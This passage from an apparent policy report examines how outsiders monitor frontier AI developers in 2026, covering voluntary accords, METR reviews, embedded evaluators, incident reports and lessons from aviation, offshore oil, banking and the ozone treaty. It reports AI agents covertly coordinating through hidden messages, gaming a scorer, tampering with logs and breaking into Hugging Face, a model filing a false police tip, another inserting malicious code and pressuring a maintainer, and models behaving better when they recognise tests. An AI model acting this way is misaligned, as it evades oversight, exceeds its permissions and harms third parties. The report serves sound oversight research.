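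Its first action was to tell companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behavior by their products (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. Clayton said the public wanted to see the government as "the cop on the beat", but *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that he was still considering whether to make incident reports mandatory. The directive therefore probably created no enforceable duty.

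*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a July Bloomberg report that the administration was considering a new watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organization that most American brokerage firms must join. It writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees its work. An AI version could use the industry's money and expertise without giving the industry the final say.

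The Accord contains only part of that design. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly and develop standards, but no company has to join, nobody can punish a member, and no public body approves the standards. Compulsory membership would almost certainly need an act of Congress. Trump had ruled out federal AI regulation by early October, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, although Clayton, a former SEC chairman, was still citing financial regulation as an example.

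### Comparing orders with pledges

| | Orders and requests to single companies | The Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Took two models offline within hours | Three months from signing to the deadline for hiring an auditor |
| Legal certainty | Binding on Anthropic, but on disputed authority; a request in OpenAI's case | Clearly not binding |
| Equal treatment of rivals | One company at a time, with no published standard | The same promises from six companies and none from the rest |
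| Demand on government expertise | High, because officials must judge a model's safeguards quickly | Low at first, because companies and auditors do the checking |

Commerce could issue the export letter quickly partly because it did not have to publish evidence or consult other agencies. That speed would be valuable in a real emergency. But if Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is right, it also meant that a product with hundreds of millions of users was shut down over a minor finding, and correcting the mistake took more than two weeks.

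Both methods also treated rivals unequally. Anthropic says that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale, could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 did. The reported complaint came from Amazon, which develops its own models. The Accord doesn't single out one company, but it leaves out Microsoft and Amazon. Amazon made the best American open-weight model in Raschka's December comparison.

The Accord may have slightly more legal force than it appears to. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the task force. If a signatory falsely told customers that it had passed an independent audit, the commission might have a case, but it would find it much harder to act against a company that quietly skipped the audit.

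Relying on auditors only postpones the government's need for expertise, because someone will eventually have to check the auditors' work. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. Several bills would replace the voluntary measures with binding ones.

### Self-policing and the American lead

The argument for self-policing is that the United States leads in AI because its companies move quickly, and that official approval would slow them while Chinese developers continued. Companies also understand their own systems better than officials do, and detailed technical rules could soon become outdated. The possible delay is significant because the best models usually gain about three and a half points on Epoch's index in 90 days, roughly the gap between Google and the leaders in October. In 30 days they gain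 just over one point.

A review of a finished model delays its release, but the company can keep training the next one. ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that holding back releases would reduce the United States' lead only slightly. The case for self-policing is therefore stronger as an argument against limits on research than against checks before release. It also assumes that companies can prevent accidents serious enough to provoke a harsher response, and the Hugging Face attack had already brought one company into court.

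A voluntary pact also leaves companies that comply vulnerable to those that don't. As in the low-risk case of the two-lab example, a company can gain by breaking its promise while its rivals keep theirs, and the Accord sets no penalty to offset that gain. Because the Accord doesn't require companies to publish their audits, a careful signatory may not find out that a rival has cut corners. The Accord also gives signatories no protection against companies that never signed.

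This exposure is small now, because hiring an auditor and forming a committee cost a frontier developer very little. It would grow if an auditor advised one company to delay a model for two months while its competitors' auditors, using different standards, raised no objection. A binding federal rule would solve that problem among American companies, but it would leave them as exposed to Chinese developers as the Accord does.

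## Monitoring compliance: what auditors, embedded evaluators and incident reports reveal

The White House Accord depends on auditors to check whether companies keep their promises. California's case against OpenAI depends partly on incidents that the state says the company refused to describe in full. Both require outsiders to learn what happens inside a frontier developer. Outsiders have five main ways to do this, none of which gives them the power to halt a model.

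| Channel | What an outsider can see | Who pays | Who can withhold information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reports | What the company decides, or has, to publish | The company | The company |
| External review | A fuller internal report, sometimes with data and interviews | Varies; METR raises its own money | The company, on agreed terms |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal systems, records and staff | Anthropic pays Accenture; METR raises its own money | The company, on agreed terms |
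| Incident reports | Events that the company has noticed and considers reportable | The company and the agency that reads them | The company at first, then often the state |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever their job allowed them to see | The whistleblower, sometimes with a career | The whistleblower, who may owe the company confidentiality |

### Published reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports contain much more than state law requires, so they are a fair test of what publication can achieve. In the August 2026 edition, which covers the period up to July 15, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it does not plan to release.

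The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlighted an admission that most coverage had missed. Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these filters, until April 2026. The filters were the most concrete product of its earlier safety policy, and a reader of its public documents would probably have assumed they were always on.

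The public learned of the gap roughly four months after it closed, because Anthropic chose to report it. A less candid company could have left it out. If enforcers punish an admitted lapse as heavily as a concealed one, companies will admit less, but if they never punish admitted lapses, a company can break a duty and then confess without penalty.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An external reviewer can check a company's reasoning against material that the public never sees, but the terms of access vary widely. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which can make their results less rigorous. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose a common way to describe the access an evaluator received, so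 that readers can judge how much to trust a clean result.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since October 2025, and its criticism has had some effect. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. METR then published the original review alongside an updated one that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

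In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed whether the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low in July, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic makes its argument in steps, much like a safety case. It claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm. It also considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects its behavior everywhere. A model might still misbehave only in particular situations, and Anthropic relies largely on monitoring and technical barriers to prevent a catastrophe in those cases.

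Jurkovic and colleagues, all of METR, called their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and its feedback did not change any of the reviewers' conclusions.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

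For anyone writing a safety requirement, the reason a review finds low risk is more important than the finding itself. If strong safeguards keep the risk low, the next model may be safe too, but if limited capability keeps it low, the finding becomes weaker with every improvement. The review appeared 14 weeks after the date it covers, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 less than three weeks later. A requirement for outside review therefore needs an expiry date, or a duty to repeat the review when a much more capable model arrives.

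METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, was based on much better access, because Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An outside opinion is particularly useful in a borderline case, because the company may have a reason to prefer one answer.

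METR also found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot, making METR's work harder to check. He said the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could help others go faster. Those are good reasons to keep the details from rivals, but not from a regulator that could read the unredacted version in confidence.

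The terms of the November review allowed METR to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. This gives readers some protection, even though they can't examine that material themselves.

Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only in limited circumstances. METR's first review came out four months before that policy existed, so reviews have probably happened more because the company was willing than because any rule required them. A developer that received a damaging review could therefore choose not to ask for another.

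### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators can look for evidence beyond what the company selected for the finished report that a reviewer reads. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organizations.

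| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | What falls within the scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | No veto for Anthropic | Independent, but OpenAI can request delays |
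| Redaction | Narrowly defined categories, which METR can publicly dispute | Confidential information |

Anthropic's written terms for METR are stronger, but OpenAI has divided the work among more organizations. Delaying publication can do as much harm as a redaction, because a warning about a model is less useful once the model has been released. The harm depends largely on how often OpenAI asks for delays and whether the assessors agree to them.

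Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites an earlier Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant power over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The day before Anthropic announced METR's access, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access.

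Anthropic gives its other evaluators weaker rights than METR. It is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio in the lowest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, so an outsider checking one of the gravest risks currently works under the most restrictive terms. Anthropic has said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access after the review.

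Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change course, whereas METR can publish a warning but cannot delay a training run, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

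Even without that authority, an outsider's request for records can lead a company to find incidents it had missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had reached the internet, and disclosed three break-ins into other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company discovered them in August while gathering records METR had requested, before METR had examined anything.

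Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found no further incidents of similar severity. Six evaluators each reading 100 of the flagged transcripts a day would need about 42 years to finish. Embedded evaluators therefore have to rely on automated monitoring built by the company, which often uses the same kind of model being monitored.

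The best use of a small team is probably to attack that monitoring and see what gets past it. A METR employee spent three weeks in March testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and in October one employee each from METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring. Both tests uncovered new vulnerabilities. Legislators could require such a test more easily than they could define adequate monitoring, and the company could fix what the testers found.

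METR's access to more than one developer also matters for conditional promises, which need evidence about rivals. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from AI agents used inside the companies. But precautions to protect trade secrets make it harder to compare developers. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, and that METR's embedded team cannot share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Rivals will probably have to compare published conclusions, unless some authority can see the evidence behind all of them.

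### Who noticed the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI had the first chance to catch the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. Those agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each was supposed to work alone. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, agents in training runs had been leaving each other notes since May in Artifactory, an internal service for installing software. By late May they had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

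According to The Indian Express' *How did OpenAI's agent swarm hack Hugging Face?*, OpenAI's security researchers investigated after the agents' activity caused the service to fail. They fixed the flaw, cleared the message board and let the tests resume. OpenAI acknowledges that the researchers did not grasp the wider implications. On July 8, the agents rebuilt their board by hiding messages in directory names.

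The staff had seen the evidence but treated it mainly as a software problem. More reporting rules would not have helped at that point, because nobody at OpenAI thought there was a serious incident to report. Hugging Face's own alarms then seem to have exposed the break-in. Its forensic team reconstructed about 17,600 of the intruders' actions from its logs, but could learn little from them about why the intruders took those actions.

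The outside investigation supplied much of the missing information. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research report on a total of six days' work at OpenAI's offices. The investigation covered more than 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

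According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents had found within four hours a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then cooperated for days on ways to make the automated scorer accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Earlier accounts had suggested that they wanted the answers. Securing the answers would therefore not remove an agent's reason to study the scorer.

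noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. An auditor who trusts a company's logs could therefore be misled even if the company is honest. METR has since argued that developers should protect the tools that record agents' actions as carefully as their most critical security systems.

METR was not paid for the work, which removes one reason to doubt it, but OpenAI set important limits. OpenAI invited the investigators, could redact their report and defined the incident period as July 7–13, although the investigators looked back as far as June 26. The report came out more than six weeks after the attack ended. It could not show how common such failures were. That became clearer only with California's complaint.

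METR had proposed a more thorough approach in July. According to The Decoder, it wanted independent investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators would also trace the behavior to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. That seems reasonable for a serious incident, provided a shorter first report comes out quickly.

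### The false police tip

Incident reports depend on the company noticing the incident. Anthropic's October disclosure of improper actions on real websites shows how a small incident can go unnoticed. In July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to create and carry out examples of how to use web pages. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that the model found a page about an unsolved murder, filled in the form with an invented tip and sent it to the police.

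The form belonged to the Philadelphia police, whose system marked the tip as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". That delay includes the time Anthropic took to find the tip as well as the time it took to tell anyone, so it does not show how long the company knew about the tip before reporting it.

Three things probably made the tip hard to find. The model's instructions prohibited some sensitive actions but did not mention submitting forms, so a monitor looking for broken rules might have passed over it. The spam filter kept the tip from detectives who might have complained. Anthropic's large searches that summer targeted break-ins, which are much more severe than a false form. None of this excuses the delay, because the company had given a model access to the live internet without a reliable way of noticing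 what it did there.

Afterward, Anthropic strengthened its monitoring and suspended internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its controls worked. That response addresses the cause better than a shorter deadline would. California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that looks less carefully gets a later deadline. The tip would not have counted as a critical safety incident anyway, because nobody was hurt and the risk of catastrophe did not increase.

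A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring companies to keep complete logs, search them on a fixed schedule and report how long each incident went undetected. Outsiders could plant harmless test incidents to measure how many each company finds. Financial and security firms use similar tests on their own controls.

### When a model recognizes the test

Much of the evidence for compliance comes from testing a model and recording what it does. These results are evidence about ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way there as it does in tests. A model that recognizes a test may behave better, even without a plan to deceive anyone, because training has rewarded good behavior in situations that look like tests.

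Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, recognizes 80% of tests, and never misbehaves in a test it recognizes. It would misbehave in only 1% of tests. If the next version recognized 96% of tests, the measured rate would fall to 0.2%, although the model would be just as dangerous in real use. Under a rule that allowed release below 0.5%, the second version would pass and the first would fail. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and OpenAI found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra.

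It is also dangerous for a model to mistake a real situation for a test. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented fake identities to pressure the person who maintained it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model often justified its actions by treating real targets as simulated. It continued even after repeatedly receiving information that the targets were real people. In Anthropic's four break-ins, Claude had been told there was no internet connection, but there was one because of a misconfiguration. To behave well in such cases, the model would have had to distrust what its testers told it.

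Anthropic restarted the Mythos 5 transcript from a point before the attack and let models continue from there. Mythos 5 attacked in 83% of its replays, while the rates for three other models ranged from 0% to 13%. A replay starts from real use, so it is less artificial than an invented scenario, but it only tests for failures that someone has already found. An auditor would also need to review logs of ordinary use and try to defeat the monitoring.

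### Whistleblowers

Employees can see things that no outsider would think to ask about, such as the rushed testing that OpenAI staff described to journalists in 2024. In autumn 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and said publicly that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Robinson's argument that the problem lies in the companies' culture, at a deeper level than specific rules or laws.

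Robinson's job makes his warning credible, since few people knew better how the published reports compared with the work behind them. But an official cannot easily act on a complaint about culture, and could do more with a report that a particular test did not take place, even if it mattered less. OpenAI also fired three safety researchers that week. Mowshowitz says the company felt forced to, and the dismissals alone do not show that it was punishing people for speaking out.

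California's SB 53 gives some employees a safer way to raise concerns than resigning. It forbids developers to retaliate against staff who assess or manage critical safety risks for telling the attorney general or federal authorities about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An engineer outside the safety teams who sees a serious problem may have less protection under these provisions.

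Whistleblowers are a poor substitute for routine inspection because people speak up irregularly, often after months of frustration. They are more useful alongside it. An embedded evaluator who can hold private interviews gives worried employees someone to tell, and can check their claims against internal records before anyone has to resign.

### Independence and the supply of evaluators

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for the role it now has. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, only authority that Anthropic can revoke, and ties that would disqualify a financial auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees.

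METR's published criticism of Anthropic counts against the view that these ties make it too lenient, but none of its findings forced Anthropic to delay anything. A negative finding that would cost the company months of revenue would be a harder test of a reviewer's independence, and METR has not yet faced that test. Gyges is right about authority in any case.

Funding is a more obvious problem with the other evaluators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture to place evaluators inside it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Under a pooled scheme, developers would pay into a common fund that hires the evaluators. If the fund also assigned them, no company could replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one. METR avoids this dependence by raising its own money and received about $71 million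 in commitments over six months in 2026, but donors are unlikely to support enough organizations to cover the whole industry.

Outside evaluators are already scarce. Anthropic's and OpenAI's announcements name six organizations: METR, SecureBio, Accenture, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic is also talking to Hugging Face. Redwood Research and the British and American government institutes add three more, but the organizations' specialties differ, so they cannot simply replace one another. METR is involved with both companies, the four-company pilot and the Hugging Face investigation, so any blind spot it has would affect much of the industry's outside scrutiny. It is also an attractive target for thieves. It reported two security incidents in 2026, though it believes no sensitive information was lost.

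If each of the Accord's six signatories wanted an audit team the size of METR's at Anthropic, together they would need 36 people who understand frontier models, have no stake in the companies and can keep secrets. That is a small number for the industry, but such people are scarce, and the developers are trying to hire them too. Companies may end up with auditors who can check paperwork but not judge whether a monitoring system works.

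The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that would make such differences visible. The lowest resembles today's limited outside testing, and the highest would give enough confidence to support an international treaty. If a law or contract named the required level, a company could not satisfy it with a brief review of documents. Regulators could begin with a level that existing auditors can provide and raise it as more of them gain experience.

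## Other industries: delegated checks, safety cases and rules conditional on rivals

Regulators in other fields have also had too few specialists to check everything themselves, and companies have feared falling behind rivals if they alone were careful. Aviation, offshore oil, finance and the treaty that protects the ozone layer each dealt with part of this problem, and all four have records long enough to show what went wrong.

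### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify the design of every American airliner, and for more than 50 years it has delegated part of that work to people in the industry. By 2018, four manufacturers were approving about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Most countries' aviation authorities also delegate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel, concluded in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the authority stays closely involved.

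Until 2005, the FAA appointed individual engineers as its representatives, and they dealt directly with an FAA contact. Under a new program, large manufacturers appointed the representatives themselves, and company managers handled most communication with the agency. This saved the FAA time but made it harder for representatives to raise concerns. At Boeing, about 45 FAA employees, only six of them senior engineers, oversaw roughly 1,500 representatives.

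The FAA was supposed to review new and safety-critical features itself. On the 737 MAX, however, it delegated 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016. The delegated work came to include safety documents for MCAS, new software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

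Boeing was racing to compete with a new Airbus model. In 2013 its employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing representative acting for the FAA agreed. In March 2016, managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later, FAA officials who did not know about the redesign gave Boeing permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. Four such representatives knew that a test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, which the pilot considered catastrophic. The House Committee's staff found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

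Democratic staff wrote the House report, but other reviews support its main findings. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing's program did not give its representatives enough independence, and that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. An auditor who checked only for compliance could therefore have approved the plane.

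Penalties had done little to change Boeing's conduct. In 2015 the company settled 13 FAA enforcement investigations for $12 million, with up to $24 million more due if it broke the agreement. Its gross profits exceeded $80 billion over roughly the period of the violations.

An AI regulator that relies on private assessors could avoid some of these mistakes by appointing the assessors itself and letting them contact it directly and confidentially. It would also need to have its own staff examine new kinds of hazard. If a developer changes a model after testing, the regulator would need to require a new assessment, because more training or new tools can make a model more dangerous, much as the redesign made MCAS more dangerous.

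AI regulators could also learn from how the FAA restored its trust in Boeing. After the crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX, which confirm that each plane is safe to fly. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) returned the task to Boeing in July, after eight months in which the two reached similar findings on production quality. An AI regulator could likewise assess some models itself and compare its results with those of private auditors. But Boeing builds hundreds of planes a year, while a developer releases only a few frontier models, so the comparison would take much longer to become convincing.

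### Offshore safety cases after Piper Alpha

On July 6, 1988, an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea, and killed 167 men. A maintenance crew had removed a safety valve from a pump, and the night shift started the pump without knowing the valve was missing. Gas leaked and exploded. Neighboring platforms kept sending oil toward Piper Alpha, which fed the fire.

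A government inspector had visited the platform the month before. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found such visits too superficial to test how the operator managed safety. The government accepted all 106 recommendations in his 1990 report. One was to move safety oversight from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

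Another was to require a safety case for every installation. The operator had to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident and show that it was controlling them, including by providing a refuge where workers could survive until they escaped. Britain introduced the changes in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1989 | New regulations require emergency shutdown valves on pipelines |
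| April 1991 | The HSE takes over offshore safety |
| May 1993 | The safety case regulations take effect |
| November 1993 | Operators of existing installations must have submitted their safety cases |
| November 1995 | No installation may operate unless the HSE has accepted its safety case |
| 1995–1996 | Further regulations cover fire, management and design, and require independent checks of safety-critical equipment |

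The valves came first because they fixed a known problem and were easy to inspect. The two years between submission and acceptance gave the HSE time to study the cases and ask for changes while existing platforms kept operating. This approach suits a regulator that is still hiring, but it is too slow for AI. Developers would replace their models several times in two years, so an AI regulator would need to start with the most dangerous uses and reach decisions within months.

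British waters have had no disaster on the same scale since, and serious leaks of oil and gas have become much less common. These results are hard to attribute to the safety case alone, because equipment, management and other regulations also changed in those years, and there was no similar group of platforms without safety cases for comparison.

A safety case can also fail completely. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, finished the year before, should have identified the danger from fuel near a hot air duct. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the case had assumed the plane was safe because it had flown for decades.

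In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) warn that safety cases for frontier AI could become what they call "paper safety", documents that merely rubber-stamp a conclusion. In other industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. AI researchers have mostly written arguments for releasing a finished model, often on the grounds that tests found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and the final tests are only part of the evidence.

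The criticism is fair, and developers could answer part of it by starting the safety case before training and covering internal use. But AI developers have no accepted method for calculating the chance that a model will escape its controls, so their safety cases would depend much more on judgment than offshore ones do. Offshore engineers can calculate how a fire spreads or how long a wall will hold, so the HSE could set a limit of about 1 in 1,000 on the yearly chance of an accident making the refuge unusable.

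### Bank examiners and company auditors

The bank examiners to whom Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators have a government agency's powers behind them, but they have still missed serious problems.

In 2012 a London trading desk at JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on complex credit investments. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that the main national bank regulator had about 65 examiners at the company. In the first three months of 2012, the desk's portfolio tripled from $51 billion to $157 billion. The unit responsible broke its risk limits more than 330 times in four months. When one important risk measure went over its limit, the bank adopted a new calculation that halved the result. The regulator received notice of both the breach and the new method but did not follow up.

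An AI developer could do something similar by changing a test just as a model approaches a capability threshold. The change might be justified, as some of Anthropic's revisions probably were. A regulator could require the company to report results under both the old and new methods for a time, so that a better score under the new method would not hide an increase in danger.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 even though its examiners had found many of its weaknesses. In its own review, the Federal Reserve counted 31 unresolved warnings, three times the average for similar banks, and concluded that supervisors had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough. The bank had roughly tripled in size in two years, and supervision had not kept up. AI developers would likewise need deadlines for fixing the problems evaluators find, and consequences for missing them, particularly when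 a company is growing quickly.

Examiners who spend years inside one bank may also come to share its views or hope for a job there. After the lead examiner at Riggs Bank went to work for the bank, Congress in 2004 imposed a one-year ban on senior examiners joining a bank they had recently supervised. A similar rule for AI evaluators would protect their independence, but it might also deter some of the few people qualified for the work.

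The bigger conflict of interest in auditing is that companies pay the firms that check their accounts. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding debts and inflating profits. After another huge fraud, at the telecommunications company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002.

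The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers auditors of public companies, sets standards and can fine or ban firms. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years. The act also banned auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit, and required lead partners to rotate off an account after five years. The company still pays the auditor, but its independent directors choose the firm rather than its managers.

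Some evidence suggests that these inspections help. Several governments refused to let the board inspect audit firms in their countries, which created a comparison group. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux found in 2016 that foreign auditors subject to inspection did better work than those that were not. For example, they were more likely to report serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls.

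Even so, the board found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023. It picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. In 2019, KPMG, one of the four largest firms, agreed to pay $50 million over misconduct that included using leaked lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. Former board employees whom KPMG had hired helped it get the lists. An inspector of AI auditors would therefore have to keep secret which audits it plans to inspect, as well as prevent conflicts of interest.

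Neither Illinois's audit law nor the White House Accord creates such a board. A board could start by repeating a few audits each year, which would take fewer experts than auditing every developer, but it would have to write standards before doing so. Financial auditors work from detailed accounting rules and can ask a bank to confirm a company's cash balance, while there are no equally settled rules for deciding whether an AI monitoring system works.

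### The Montreal Protocol

In the 1980s, manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. These chemicals damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. If one country stopped making CFCs while others continued, it could lose business to them and still suffer from their emissions.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It could take effect in 1989 only if at least 11 countries, together accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it. This protected early members from acting almost alone, without letting a single holdout block the agreement.

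Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is much more fragile, because it requires strong evidence about every relevant rival. Developers could instead agree to a duty that starts once companies with, say, two-thirds of frontier computing power have accepted it. How well this would work depends on the danger. Ozone loss depends on total emissions, so each country's cuts help. Each developer's precautions would likewise help reduce accidents with AI agents, but an agreement that leaves out a third of the industry would do less to prevent misuse, for which one unfiltered model may be enough.

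The Protocol also pressed countries to join by restricting trade with nonmembers. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from nonmembers within a year of its start, and restrictions on exports and on products containing CFCs followed. A nonmember could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the same limits. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer countries left to trade these goods with. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped pay their costs. Every country eventually joined, and the economist Scott Barrett has argued that the threat of trade restrictions was central to the treaty's success.

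The Montreal Protocol originally required richer countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the members agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. They could do this quickly because a tighter limit on a chemical already in the treaty binds all members without another round of ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI agreement could similarly let members vote to lengthen a required testing period, but bind countries to a new kind of duty only if they ratify it.

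In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a comparable trade measure for AI. Countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their frontier AI rules. He notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each product on the nuclear trade control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. That concentration would make restrictions easier to enforce.

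The plan gives a country a reason to comply only if compliance gets it the chips. The United States already restricts chip exports to China for strategic reasons, and better Chinese safety rules might not change that. Threatening to withhold chips would also put little pressure on the countries that control the supply, including the United States, where the leading developers are.

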